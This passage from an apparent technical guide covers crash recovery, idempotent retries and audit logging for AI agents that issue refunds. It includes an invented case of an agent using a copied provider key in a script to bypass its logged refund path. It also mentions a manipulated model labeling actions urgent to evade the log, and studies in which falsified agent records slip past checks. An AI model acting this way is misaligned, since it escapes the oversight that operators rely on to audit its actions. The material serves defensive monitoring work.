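| Idempotency keys, with one on the first attempt | Resends the stored request with the same key | The key's window is about to end, or the saved reply is an unclear error |
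| A lookup that can prove the request ended without an effect | Looks it up and resends only after that proof | The request remains unsettled past the alarm limit |
| A read-back and a known bound on time in flight | Waits for the bound plus the read-back's lag, then resends only if the effect is absent | The read-back is unavailable or its result unclear |
| A read-back without a known bound | Looks for the effect and records success if it finds it | The read-back is empty |
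| Neither keys nor a read-back | Does not resend | Immediately |

Some operations are safe to repeat without a key. For instance, the billing service in LIMBO refuses to refund a charge that is already fully refunded. Setting an address to a fixed value is safe to repeat only if the update checks the old value, as the refund does with `WHERE status = 'paid'`.

Li's tests show why choosing a wait depends on knowing the maximum delay. When the delay was always 90 seconds, waiting 60 seconds before the check gave an exactly-once result in 43% of episodes, and waiting 120 seconds gave 99%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait reached only 84%, and episodes took 50 simulated minutes on average. Under the same delays, keys attached by the runtime reached 94% in a minute and a half. Li chose the spread of delays, so the exact figures won't carry over to a real provider,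 but any fixed wait fails when a request stays in flight longer than the wait.

A person who takes over the refund needs the intent record, the request as sent, the time of each attempt and the result of each read-back. That person can't see into the provider's queue either, and may have to ask the provider's support staff. Whoever settles the refund should enter the result as an outcome record, with their name and the evidence. If a webhook later contradicts that record, the service adds another and raises an alarm.

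Some tools don't need this much effort. A duplicate order confirmation annoys a customer only slightly, so a team may decide in advance to resend such emails after an unclear error. For a payment, or an email that promises money, stopping is a better default than retrying.

The team has to gather most of this information itself. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared interface that lets a server attach a few yes-or-no hints to each tool. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov point out that one hint can declare a tool safe to repeat, but none provides an idempotency key or a way to look up an outcome. They collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools and found that 26% had no hints. A newer, experimental MCP feature gives the caller a handle for checking on a long-running task, but the reply containing the handle can also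 get lost, and then the caller doesn't know whether the request took effect.

The message to the agent should state that the outcome is unknown and that the agent must not repeat the refund. An error alone encourages a retry, and a promise to check can backfire. Li tested a safeguard with a message telling the model that the safeguard would check before any identical retry. With this message, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of the late-commit episodes instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate in those episodes rose from 50% to 71%, because the promised check couldn't detect requests in flight either.

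### How LogAct recovers from a crash

The executor in LogAct, the log-driven agent from the previous section, may run any code a model writes, so there is often no key to reuse and no single effect to look up. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore aim for at-most-once execution, in which a restarted executor doesn't, by default, automatically run the last action again. An outbox relay, by contrast, resends a message if delivery is uncertain, because subscribers can discard repeats.

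If the executor crashes during the refund of order 1042, recovery takes these steps:

1. The restarted executor appends a special result entry to the log, which reports the restart.
2. The driver passes this entry to the model.
3. The model proposes actions to read the log and inspect the order and the provider's records.
4. The voters check these proposals like any others, and the executor runs the approved ones.
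5. Based on the findings, the model may propose to finish the refund or undo it, and the voters check that too.

At-most-once execution can leave a refund unpaid, but a customer will probably complain about a missing 80 euros and may not report being paid twice. It also lets the model find out how far a program with many calls got. The researchers showed that an agent could resume a long file-checking job without repeating finished work. This was an easy test, because checking a file twice would have done no harm, and the researchers say they can't guarantee a clean recovery.

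The old executor may also still be running, cut off from the log by a network fault but able to reach the payment provider. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore require the new executor to block the old one's access to the surrounding services, for example by revoking its credentials, unless those services tolerate repeated calls. Revoking credentials stops new requests, but it may not cancel one that the provider has already queued. If the model inspects the order ten seconds after the restart, finds no refund and proposes a new one, the late-commit timeline repeats. A rule-based voter can prevent this by rejecting any refund on an order with an open intent record, unless the request reuses the original key or someone has settled the first call.

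## Testing with deliberate crashes, and what the safeguards cost

Recovery code rarely runs in normal operation. The refund service may pay thousands of refunds before it crashes between making a payment and recording the outcome, so months without trouble are little evidence that recovery works. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a handbook on evaluating and operating such agents, advises teams to test recovery by injecting failures rather than assume from an architecture diagram that it works.

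### A crash test for the refund path

The test replaces the payment provider with a small program, the test target. The test target has its own database, where it records every request it receives and every refund it pays. The refund service can't read or write that database. If the test counted refunds from the action log instead, it would only compare the log with itself.

A process can die at any instant, but few of these instants need a test. *Finding Crash-Consistency Bugs with Bounded Black-Box Crash Testing* (2018), a study of file systems, simulated crashes only after persistence points, the moments when data becomes durable. A crash in the middle of an operation can have several correct results, which makes it hard to check. The refund has three durable changes: the intent record, the payment and the outcome record. Together with the dispatch of the request, they leave five places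 to kill the service:

| Where the service dies | Refunds at the target after the crash | Action log after the crash | Correct state after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intent record commits | 0 | no entry | No refund and no entry, until the caller asks again |
| After the intent record, before dispatch | 0 | intent only | One refund, outcome `succeeded` |
| After dispatch, before the target pays | 0, with a request waiting | intent only | One refund, outcome `succeeded` |
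| After the target pays, before the outcome record commits | 1 | intent only | One refund, outcome `succeeded` |
| After the outcome record | 1 | intent and outcome | One refund, and no new payment |

The log looks the same after three of these crashes. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for an agent runtime, allows recovery to abandon an intent only if dispatch certainly hadn't started, and a dead process never counts as evidence that a call didn't run. The refund service resends the stored request with its original key, so its recovery doesn't depend on whether the first call ran.

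A function at each place can end the process on demand:

```python
def kill_point(name):
    if os.environ.get("KILL_AT") == name:
        os._exit(73)   # ends the process at once, without cleanup
```

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, used the same call to crash a runtime for agents' tool calls. Raising an exception is no substitute, because the program would then run error handlers that a real crash skips. One run of the test goes like this:

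1. Create a fresh order 1042 and start the service with one kill point switched on.
2. Send it a recorded tool call for a refund of 80 euros.
3. Confirm from the exit code that the process died at the kill point.
4. Restart the service with the kill point off, let recovery run, and repeat the tool call with the same action identifier.
5. Let the target finish every request it still holds.
6. Compare the action log with the target's record.

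To test the crash between dispatch and payment, the test program kills the service from outside while the target holds the request. If the target releases the request only after recovery has finished, the run also covers the late refund described in the previous section. Li's sandbox likewise completes all requests still in flight when an episode ends, so that any late duplicate is counted.

Each kill point needs many runs. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes a fault in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, which saves a finished task's results and the next checkpoint through a shared pool of threads in no fixed order. At the same injected crash point, one machine repeated the task's outside effects and another didn't. Even 100 clean runs leave some doubt. If a fault appears in 3% of independent runs, the chance that 100 runs all miss it is

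0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

or about one in twenty.

The test can also be faulty. Trofimov and Novikov tried their tool for comparing database snapshots on known changes and found that it skipped large tables, so every comparison of shopping carts showed no differences. A team should therefore break the refund service on purpose, for instance by removing the intent record, and confirm that the test reports the damage. Waghmare and Sufi disabled five safeguards one at a time, and their existing tests detected all five removals.

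Killing the service doesn't imitate a power cut, because the database and the operating system keep running and can still write their buffers to disk. So this test would pass even with `synchronous_commit = off`. To check that setting, the team has to cut the power to a test machine running the database.

### What to count

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, defines outcomes that suit this comparison. For the refund they are:

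- Orphaned effect: the target paid, but the log has no outcome record.
- Lost effect: the log reports success, but the target paid nothing.
- Duplicate effect: the target paid more than once for the same action identifier.
- Ambiguous outcome: the service can't determine whether the target paid.
- Unresolved entry: the action is still open after a recovery attempt.

If the test program copies the target's record into a table called `target_effects`, one query supplies most of these counts:

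```sql
SELECT action_id, i.request, o.result,
       coalesce(t.refunds, 0) AS refunds
  FROM action_intents i
  LEFT JOIN action_outcomes o USING (action_id)
  FULL JOIN (SELECT action_id, count(*) AS refunds
               FROM target_effects
              GROUP BY action_id) t USING (action_id);
```

A row with a refund but no `result` is an orphaned effect. If `request` is also empty, the money moved without any earlier record, which breaks the first property from the opening section. A row with an intent but no `result` is unresolved, whether or not the target paid. Ambiguity doesn't appear in the query because it concerns what the service reports to its caller. The test should also flag any row with both a `rejected` result and a paid refund. It should compare the total paid on each order with the amount requested, since a second refund under a new identifier looks correct on its own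 row.

A success reply from the service doesn't reliably show that an action took effect only once. In Waghmare and Sufi's crash test, all 60 restarts ended with a success reply, but 25 had left a duplicate effect. Their runtime could send a call to either of two suppliers, A or B, and it preferred B after the restart. In the refund example, the system of a shop with two payment providers would send the refund through one, crash, and then try the other.

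| Where the runtime kept its state | Did suppliers discard repeats? | Duplicates: killed after the effect, before the reply | Duplicates: killed after the runtime had the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Yes | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Memory | No | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| File on disk | Yes | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| File on disk | No | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The remaining 20 runs crashed before any effect and produced no duplicates. When the runtime kept its state in memory, it lost its record of supplier A on restart and sent the call to B, which had no record of the idempotency key. With the state saved in a file, the runtime sent the call back to A, and whether this caused a duplicate depended on whether A recognised the repeat. An intent record should therefore include the provider as well as the key. The suppliers were simulated and each cell has only five runs, so the counts show how the mechanisms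 work, not how often production systems fail.

### Ten faults and seven versions of one runtime

Xu's study is larger and separates more mechanisms. The runtime sends tool calls to a controlled target, which can append an alert, create or update a ticket, or change a case's state if the case is still in the expected state. The target records its effects in a SQLite database separate from the runtime's ledger.

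The tool calls come from 96 responses that Xu had collected from two language models on 24 constructed cases. Every version of the runtime received the same responses, so differences between versions can't come from variation in the models' output. Xu ran 7,513 trials on a Windows computer and another 7,513 on a Linux cloud machine. On each machine, 4,000 trials had no fault, 2,250 injected faults into the main configurations, 1,075 tested versions with a part removed (ablations), and 188 tested recovery.

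The ten fault classes, with their equivalents for the refund, are:

| Injected fault | Equivalent for order 1042 |
|---|---|
| Invalid or outdated authority | The agent's permission to refund has expired |
| Crash after the reservation | The service dies right after the intent record |
| Crash in flight, before the effect | It dies before the provider pays |
| Response lost or delayed after the effect | The provider pays, but the reply is missing or late |
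| Crash after the effect, before completion | The provider pays and the service dies before the outcome record |
| Error while saving evidence | The provider's reply can't be written to disk |
| Error while completing the ledger entry | The outcome record fails to commit |
| Pause, resume or hard stop | An operator interrupts the agent |
| Replay or duplicate delivery | The same request arrives twice |
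| Tampering with evidence | Somebody edits the saved reply |

Xu compared four configurations and three ablations:

| Version | What it does |
|---|---|
| Fail-open baseline | Keeps everything in memory and runs calls even without valid authority |
| Fail-closed baseline | Also keeps everything in memory, but refuses calls without valid authority |
| Durable-log baseline | Adds authority records and an ordinary log on disk, but no reservation before the call |
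| Full runtime | Adds a ledger with reservation and completion, idempotency at the target, reconciliation and sealed evidence |
| Full runtime without the ledger bundle | Lacks the reservation, the in-flight record, the completion transaction and the check for repeats before dispatch |
| Full runtime without reconciliation | Doesn't consult the target after a crash |
| Full runtime without sealing | Doesn't protect or verify the history of the evidence |

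The reservation plays the part of an intent record and the completion that of an outcome record. The runtime may complete an entry only after it has saved evidence of the call. These were the main results, with identical counts on both machines:

| What Xu counted | Full runtime | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised effects | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 in the fail-open baseline |
| Duplicate effects after a crash or replay | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 in each of the three baselines |
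| Orphaned effects | 0 of 170 | 170 of 170 without the ledger bundle |
| Successful recoveries | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 without the ledger bundle |
| Ambiguous outcomes after a post-effect crash | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 without reconciliation |
| Detected tampering | 89 of 89 | 0 of 89 without sealing |

### Why the ledger and reconciliation fail differently

The version without the ledger bundle left 170 orphaned effects. This follows almost directly from the definition, since an effect is orphaned if the ledger has no final entry for it, and this version writes none. It produced no duplicates in 300 comparisons because the target still recognised repeated keys. It also had no unresolved states in 200 comparisons, because an action that never entered the ledger can't remain open there. A monitor that counts open entries would therefore have shown this version as healthy, even though the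 ledger recorded none of its effects.

The runtime computes each key from the action identifier and a hash of the request, so it can recreate the key after a restart without a ledger. This worked because Xu replayed fixed responses. A live model might not repeat its responses word for word.

Without reconciliation, the ledger has an entry, but it stays marked as in flight. When the request arrives again, the runtime finds the unfinished entry and reports an ambiguous outcome instead of sending the call. That prevents a duplicate, but the ledger doesn't show whether the target acted before the crash. All 100 outcomes therefore stayed ambiguous, and all 100 effects counted as orphaned. The full runtime checked the target, found the effect and completed the entry.

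A team that counted only duplicates would have found no problem with either version. For order 1042, the customer would have the right amount of money, but one version would have no record of the refund and the other would have an entry that nobody could close.

Xu's test program hadn't kept proof of which fault occurred in the original 500 trials with lost or delayed responses on each machine, so Xu treated those results as unknown. After seeing the other results, Xu planned 500 new trials per machine with better records, though one Windows trial never finished. In the new trials, each baseline repeated an effect in 66 of 100 trials, while the full runtime never did. Without reconciliation, every observed trial stayed ambiguous. Confirming the exit code in the refund test guards against losing results for lack of proof that the intended fault occurred.

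All 66 repeats were new alerts or ticket updates. None of the 34 trials that moved a case to a new state repeated the change, because the target checked the old state first. The order update does the same kind of check with `WHERE status = 'paid'`. The count of 66 includes ticket updates that wrote the same value twice, so it overstates the practical harm.

### How far the results carry

The study shows convincingly that suppressing duplicates and learning the outcome of an action are separate jobs in this runtime. It can't show how often either fails in practice, because Xu injected every fault. The 170 comparisons behind the orphan result come from only 12 cases and 21 distinct requests, and Xu warns against treating such repetitions as independent. The two machines ran the same code on the same inputs, so their agreement isn't an independent replication either.

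The ledger ablation removes four parts at once, so it can't show whether the intent record alone would have prevented the orphans or whether the runtime also needs the in-flight mark.

The target also made recovery unusually easy, because Xu's team built it to honour keys and answer lookups, and it ran on the same host as the runtime. None of the ten faults, as Xu describes them, leaves a request in a queue to take effect after the lookup. Li's agents most often failed despite checking in that case, so readers shouldn't expect the perfect recovery score from a payment provider that queues requests.

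Xu wrote this preprint alone and didn't publish the data or code with it. It has not been peer reviewed, but a later revision with additional authors is under consideration at a journal. Until other researchers repeat the experiment with their own target, the study is mainly useful as a model for a team's own test.

### The cost in time and storage

Xu measured how many operations per second each main configuration completed when nothing failed:

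| Version | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-open baseline | 20.57 | 318.81 |
| Fail-closed baseline | 21.50 | 319.16 |
| Durable-log baseline | 11.65 | 163.21 |
| Full runtime | 3.00 | 41.94 |

Refusing calls without valid authority didn't measurably reduce throughput. Durable logging roughly halved it, and the full runtime reached about a quarter of that halved rate, or one-seventh of the fail-open baseline. The full runtime needed a median of four more SQLite transactions per action. Xu didn't time its parts separately, so the figures don't show which safeguard causes the slowdown.

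The ratio sounds worse than the delay. If the operations ran one after another, the full runtime on Linux added

1 ÷ 41.94 − 1 ÷ 318.81 ≈ 0.021 seconds

per operation. As in the LogAct measurements, waiting for the model takes far longer, so a support agent would hardly notice. The Windows machine wrote to an external USB drive at low priority. Its median latency rose by about 91 milliseconds, but the slowest twentieth of operations took at least 1.3 seconds longer than the slowest twentieth in the baseline. A team should measure these slow cases on its own storage, because a runtime with a short timeout would turn them into ambiguous outcomes.

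Waghmare and Sufi's figures are far smaller than Xu's. The median call took 0.20 milliseconds with the replay state in memory and 0.42 milliseconds when the runtime forced that state to disk each time. They kept their event log in memory for this test and used a fast workstation, so the comparison with Xu mainly shows how much latency depends on the storage and on what the runtime writes.

The full runtime also stored about 10 kilobytes more per action than the fail-open baseline. An agent that makes one change every five seconds around the clock would add

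17,280 actions × 10,204 bytes ≈ 176 megabytes a day.

At 10 writes a second, as in the earlier example, this comes to 8.8 gigabytes a day, ten times the earlier estimate, which assumed 1 kilobyte per entry.

### When the log is unavailable

If the refund service can't store the intent record, it can still refuse the call before any money moves. If it stores the intent record but can't store the outcome record, it is too late to refuse because the provider may already have paid.

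Xu's evidence faults occurred after the runtime had dispatched the call, while it was flushing a file or its directory to disk or writing the seal. The runtime required saved evidence to complete the entry, so 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. In 25 comparisons across the wider study, the fail-open baseline finished correctly and the full runtime didn't, although each produced exactly one effect on the target.

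*Beyond Approved Actions* reports a similar drawback. Ninety runs stopped after saving the correct business data but before saving the final record, and the system withheld all further work in each. Leaving such an entry open is still safer than guessing the outcome, but the service should keep trying to save it. Once storage returns, reconciliation with the provider can supply the missing outcome.

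The team has to choose what happens to calls that haven't gone out yet when they can't be logged. SQL Server, Microsoft's database, has a setting for this in its audit log. According to Microsoft's *CREATE SERVER AUDIT (Transact-SQL)*, `CONTINUE`, the default, lets work go on without records, `SHUTDOWN` stops the whole server, and `FAIL_OPERATION` rejects only the actions that need an audit entry. `FAIL_OPERATION` is the closest to what an agent needs, since the agent could still read orders while refunds are blocked. But by default SQL Server may hold audit records for up to a second before it must process them, so a crash before then could presumably lose them under any of the three settings.

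Official guidance allows a system either to stop or to keep running when audit logging fails. The US security catalogue NIST SP 800-53, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-5*, requires an alert and a planned response. A stricter option, in Cloudaware's *AU-5(4) Response to Audit Logging Process Failures*, calls for a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or reduced operation, unless another log is available. A US defence rule for SQL Server, listed by STIG Viewer (2025), calls for a shutdown unless the system's documentation gives availability priority over a complete audit trail.

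The case for failing open is that a broken log shouldn't close the shop. If the log is unavailable for 43 minutes a month, an agent that fails closed delays its refunds by at most that long. An agent that fails open and makes one change every five seconds would leave

43 × 60 ÷ 5 = 516 changes

without a record. For refunds, the delay is much easier to repair. Failing open also rewards an attacker who can fill the log's disk, because everything the agent does afterwards goes unrecorded. Failing closed lets the same attacker stop all refunds, but the staff will notice that quickly.

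The answer depends on the kind of action:

| Action | If the log can't store the intent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund, email or permanent deletion | Refuse | Somebody may have to find or reverse it, and it can usually wait |
| Change to a row in the same database as its log entry | The database refuses it automatically | Both writes share a transaction |
| Reading an order | Go ahead, unless the shop must record who read the data | It changes nothing |
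| Blocking a customer account that a thief is using | Go ahead, write to a backup log and raise an alarm | Delay can do more harm than a missing entry |

The team should set the list of urgent actions in advance and keep it short. If the model could decide which actions are urgent, a manipulated model could avoid the log by labeling its actions urgent.

With a second log store, the refund service faces the choice less often. Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing passwords and keys, fails closed, meaning it answers a request only if at least one audit device (its term for a log destination) can record it. HashiCorp's *Audit devices* recommends running several. If one returns an error, Vault continues with the others, but if a write to one hangs, every request hangs too. The refund service therefore needs a time limit on each log write, after which it switches to the backup store.

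Log failures need their own tests, because failing closed works only if the program detects the failure. HashiCorp's *Blocked Audit Logging* explains that Vault keeps writing through an open file handle and doesn't check whether its audit file still exists. In the forum thread *Vault file audit log availability behaviour*, a user testing three recent versions removed all permissions from the file and then deleted it. Vault kept accepting changes, and after a restart it created an empty audit file.

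The test for the refund path should separately stop the log's database, fill its disk, make its writes hang and delete its files. During each outage, the target should receive no new refund requests. If the service sends one, that request's intent record must be readable from durable storage.

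## Finding effects that have no record

A crash test covers only refunds that go through the refund service. If the agent pays a refund some other way, the service never writes an intent record, so no open entry triggers an alarm. To find such a refund, someone has to compare the action log with a record that neither the agent nor its runtime writes.

### Why an intact log can be incomplete

Teams often protect a log with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. If someone changes the refund for order 1042 from 80 euros to 60, that entry's hash no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry. A digital signature also ties the entries to whoever holds the signing key. Anyone who controls the whole log could rebuild the chain from the changed entry onwards, so another party should hold a copy of the latest hash.

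These methods protect the entries that exist. If the agent refunds order 1057 and no program writes an entry, every hash and signature in the log still verifies.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent sends documents by email. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, passes verification, and lists three external emails for the period. The firm's mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

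Zhao also proves that an agent's own log can't show whether the agent took actions it didn't record. Suppose a firm claims that a person approved every email its agent sent. In one possible history, the agent sent two approved emails and logged both. In another, it also sent a third email without approval and didn't log it. The log is identical in both histories, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable". Signing the log doesn't help, because the signed entries are also identical.

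The claim is easier to disprove than to prove. One email in the gateway's record is enough if the agent certainly sent it and no approval in a complete list covers it.

The proof assumes that the agent and the team running it may omit actions but never invent them. Real runtimes can do both. In *Hearsay*, a preprint that Zhao cites, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified the coding agent Aider to write false records. In 14 runs, Aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. Aider's own hash chain verified on all 28 records. Comparing the records with a ledger kept outside the runtime exposed all 28 faults.

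The hash chain was certain to fail because the runtime computed the hashes over whatever it wrote. The ledger was nearly as certain to succeed, since the researchers knew what they had falsified. A harder test in the same study used 84 runs with a model from another vendor. The researchers fixed the comparison rules before any of these records existed. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms about added or changed text on the 84 unaltered records.

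Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect altered records. When Dai and colleagues gave altered and unaltered records to claude-sonnet-5, it flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones as altered. Human readers, deciding by a majority of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones.

### How an effect escapes the outbox

An agent that holds a credential for the payment provider can call the provider directly, bypassing the refund service and its outbox. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, note that agents similar to OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, need API keys and account credentials to act for their users. In the shop, an agent with command-line access might find the provider's key in a configuration file. Only the refund service should hold that key, and the network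 should block direct connections from the agent's machine to the provider. Dai and colleagues restricted their 84 runs this way, with a logging proxy as the only exit, and no other outside connection succeeded.

Code that runs inside a tool, like the earlier script that refunds every disputed order, can have effects that the tool's log entry doesn't record. Skills, the add-ons that extend OpenClaw-style agents, carry the same risk because they can include their own programs. If one of these programs sends an email while formatting a report, the log records the report but not the email.

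A runtime can also report falsely by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the whole reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In Dai and colleagues' study, the records of 19 of 28 unmodified runs lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason. The rejected calls never ran, so they left no unrecorded effects, but someone reading the record wouldn't know the model had requested them.

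Even in LogAct, which separates the agent's components, the executor reports its own results, so a faulty executor can report a refund it never made.

### When log writers overwrite each other

The runtime may send an entry for every action and still lose some of them in its own log file. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a control layer that appended each decision and result to a text file, one record per line. When one process wrote at a time, the file was complete. When several wrote at once, it lost records:

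| Processes writing at once | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

The test also produced 12 torn lines that no program could read as valid records. Jing fixed the ledger by adding a lock so that processes take turns, writing each record in a single operation, and making the process wait until the data was on disk. These changes suggest why the ledger lost data. Without a lock, two processes can both find the end of the file at byte 5,000 and write there, so the later record overwrites the earlier one. If a process writes a record in several pieces, pieces of another record can end up between them.

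After the change, Jing lost no records in five runs at each number of writers tested, up to eight, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The percentages come from deliberately simultaneous writes on one Windows computer. An agent that makes a change every few seconds would have far fewer collisions.

A hash chain may not reveal an overwritten record. If two processes read the same last entry before writing, both new records contain the same previous hash, so the chain still verifies no matter which one survives. Torn lines are easier to detect, but Jing's program silently skipped them when reading the file until a separate health check counted them.

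The shop's action log avoids this fault because PostgreSQL stores each `INSERT` as its own row. A runtime that writes to local files should use a lock, or give each process its own file and merge the files later.

### Measuring what the log contains

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, define two measures for the gaps in a log. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all:

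coverage = actions with at least one recorded field ÷ all relevant actions.

Record fidelity measures how complete the existing log entries are. It is the share of necessary fields recorded for each logged action, averaged over all logged actions.

Suppose the agent makes ten changes in a morning. To reconstruct a change, the shop needs four fields: the item changed, the new value, the earlier value and the authority for the change. The log has eight of the ten changes. Six of these entries are complete, and two have only the item and the new value. Then

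coverage = 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80,

fidelity = (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 8 = 0.875.

If the log loses the two thin entries, coverage falls to 0.60 but fidelity rises to 1, so a team should report the two numbers together. Even then, a missing refund of 2,000 euros counts as much as a missing address edit, an intent record without an outcome counts as coverage, and invented entries don't lower either number.

Nian and colleagues rate a log's protection separately from its coverage, on a scale from none through append-only and hash-chained to signed. A signed log can therefore have a coverage of 0.80. They don't say how high coverage should be. For refunds the target should be 1, because the provider has a complete list to compare against. Without an independent list like this, the total number of effects is unknown, so coverage can't be calculated.

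A fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, shows that it can be hard to tell which measure has failed. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, a researcher noticed on 4 July 2025 that Copilot sometimes opened a file and returned its contents without the audit log recording the access. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the gap more narrowly, as an audit event that didn't capture the file's name. The fault is low fidelity if the relevant action is a conversation with Copilot, because the entry existed but lacked a field, and a failure of coverage if the action is opening a particular file.

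Either way, an investigator who searched the audit log for that file would not have found the access. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* dates Microsoft's fix to 17 August 2025 and says Microsoft reportedly rated the flaw "important" but chose not to notify customers. The unlogged access was a read, which changes no data, so comparing the log with changed files wouldn't have found it, but the file server's own access record might have.

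### Matching outside records with the log

Zhao recommends naming a second writer for every class of consequential action and comparing its record with the agent's log routinely. For the shop, three such records are useful:

| Record | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Payment provider's statement | Refunds made with any of the shop's credentials | Emails and database changes |
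| Database's transaction log | Committed changes to rows, including an agent's own SQL | Reads, and anything outside the database |
| Outgoing traffic, recorded by a proxy | Requests to any outside service | Requests that avoid the proxy, and often whether a request took effect |

The comparison has to find effects missing from the log as well as log entries with no matching effect. Those entries are open, rejected or false. A separate program should fetch the outside records, using credentials that the agent and the refund service don't have. Otherwise, a fault in either could also alter the evidence.

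The program can match refunds by the action identifier in their metadata, such as `act-5521`. This query lists one Tuesday's refunds that have no entry:

```sql
SELECT s.refund_id, s.action_id, s.amount_cents, s.created_by
  FROM provider_statement s
  LEFT JOIN action_intents i USING (action_id)
 WHERE s.created_at >= '2026-11-17'
   AND s.created_at <  '2026-11-18'
   AND i.action_id IS NULL;
```

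The program runs it in the separate store that holds the action log, so `action_intents` is the log's own copy. The program must also compare amounts and check that no identifier appears on two refunds. Dai and colleagues found why the second check matters when they had a model try to get false text past their comparison. The comparison caught all new text but missed all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence, because it only checked whether the sentence appeared in the ledger. A stricter rule, which let each ledger entry account for only one sentence, stopped all 50 attempts in the next round.

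### One day of refunds

With invented numbers, suppose the provider's statement for that Tuesday lists 398 refunds, and the action log has 400 intent records from the same day. A simple comparison of the two lists gives this result:

| Result of the match | Number | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Refund with a successful entry | 388 | Normal |
| Refund with an entry from Monday | 2 | The service sent the request just before midnight |
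| Refund with an open entry | 1 | The service crashed before writing the outcome |
| Refund without an identifier, made by staff | 4 | Employees used the provider's website |
| Refund without an identifier, made with a copied key | 2 | The agent ran a script that called the provider directly |
| Refund with an identifier but no entry | 1 | The relay skipped the row |
| Successful entry without a refund | 3 | The provider booked the refund on Wednesday |
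| Rejected entry without a refund | 6 | Normal |
| Open entry without a refund | 2 | One request was in flight at midnight, and another timed out in the afternoon |

The first six rows add up to the 398 refunds on the statement. The 400 intent records consist of 388 matched entries, one open entry with a refund, and 11 entries without a refund.

Apart from the 394 normal results, 15 items need an explanation, and ten of them are false alarms. Five of the ten are refunds that fall on different days in the two lists. The query above already avoids the two from Monday because it searches intent records from any day. The three that the provider booked on Wednesday disappear when the program checks them against the next statement. The sixth false alarm, the request in flight, also disappears then if it succeeds. The other four are the staff refunds.

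To stop flagging staff refunds, the shop should give each employee and each program its own account or key at the provider, and exempt refunds by who made them. Ignoring every refund without an identifier would also hide the two refunds from the agent's script, which are the most serious finding of the day. In Zhao's email example, the shared account is one reason the fourth email remains undecidable.

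Exemptions need care in any such comparison. In an earlier test by Dai and colleagues, the rules flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records when the only exemptions were those named beforehand. With further exemptions, some written after reading the records, the rules flagged one. A team that keeps adding exemptions until the alarms stop can no longer tell whether its check works, so it should stop changing the list and then count alarms on later days.

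Five of the 15 items need action:

- For the open entry with a refund, the program adds an outcome record that cites the provider's statement.
- The request that timed out in the afternoon goes through the procedure for unknown outcomes.
- For the row that the relay skipped, somebody copies the entry from the refund service's database and looks for other skipped rows.
- For the two refunds from the script, the shop revokes the key and writes new entries, marked as found later.

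The new entries for the script can include the amount, time and order if the statement has them, but not the agent's reasons. Nian and colleagues note that nobody can recover a field afterwards if it left no trace in any surviving record. Signing the entries also proves nothing about what happened to the data before they were signed.

The statement gives a number to divide by when calculating coverage. Of the 398 refunds, four came from staff, so the agent made 394. Three of these had no entry in the log:

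coverage = 391 ÷ 394 ≈ 99.2%.

### Checking the database and the network

The provider's statement doesn't list address edits or deletions. To find unrecorded ones, a program can read the database's transaction log, as a change-capture relay does, and check that every transaction that changed a business table also contains an agent's entry. The change and its entry share a transaction number, so the check doesn't have to allow for timing differences around midnight or requests in flight.

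Suppose that on the same Tuesday, 1,240 transactions under the agent's account changed the `orders` table, and all but two contain an entry. One of the two came from a new tool whose developer forgot to make it write the entry. The other was a data correction that an administrator ran under the agent's account by mistake. It is a false alarm about the agent, but the shop should still correct the account used.

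Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, distinguish logging code built into the runtime from interception at a tool, gateway or system boundary. The proxy for outgoing traffic is of the boundary kind. For that Tuesday, it recorded 408 refund requests to the provider:

- 405 had the idempotency key of one of the 400 logged actions, and five of these were retries;
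- one had the key of the entry that the relay skipped;
- two had no key and came from the machine where the agent runs its scripts.

One action can cause several requests, so the program has to group them by key before comparing them with the log. The proxy can read keys only if it decrypts the traffic. Otherwise it can record little more than the destination, time and size of each connection, which still shows that the script's machine contacted the provider.

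Whether a second record exposes a false log entry depends on where that record is made. Dai and colleagues tested a runtime that changed a failed software test into a pass before either the model or the log received the result. Their record of the traffic between the runtime and the model therefore contained the same false result. A record of the processes on the machine exposed the change in all 11 runs in which the test had failed, because it included the test program's exit code. For a refund, the corresponding evidence is held by the provider.

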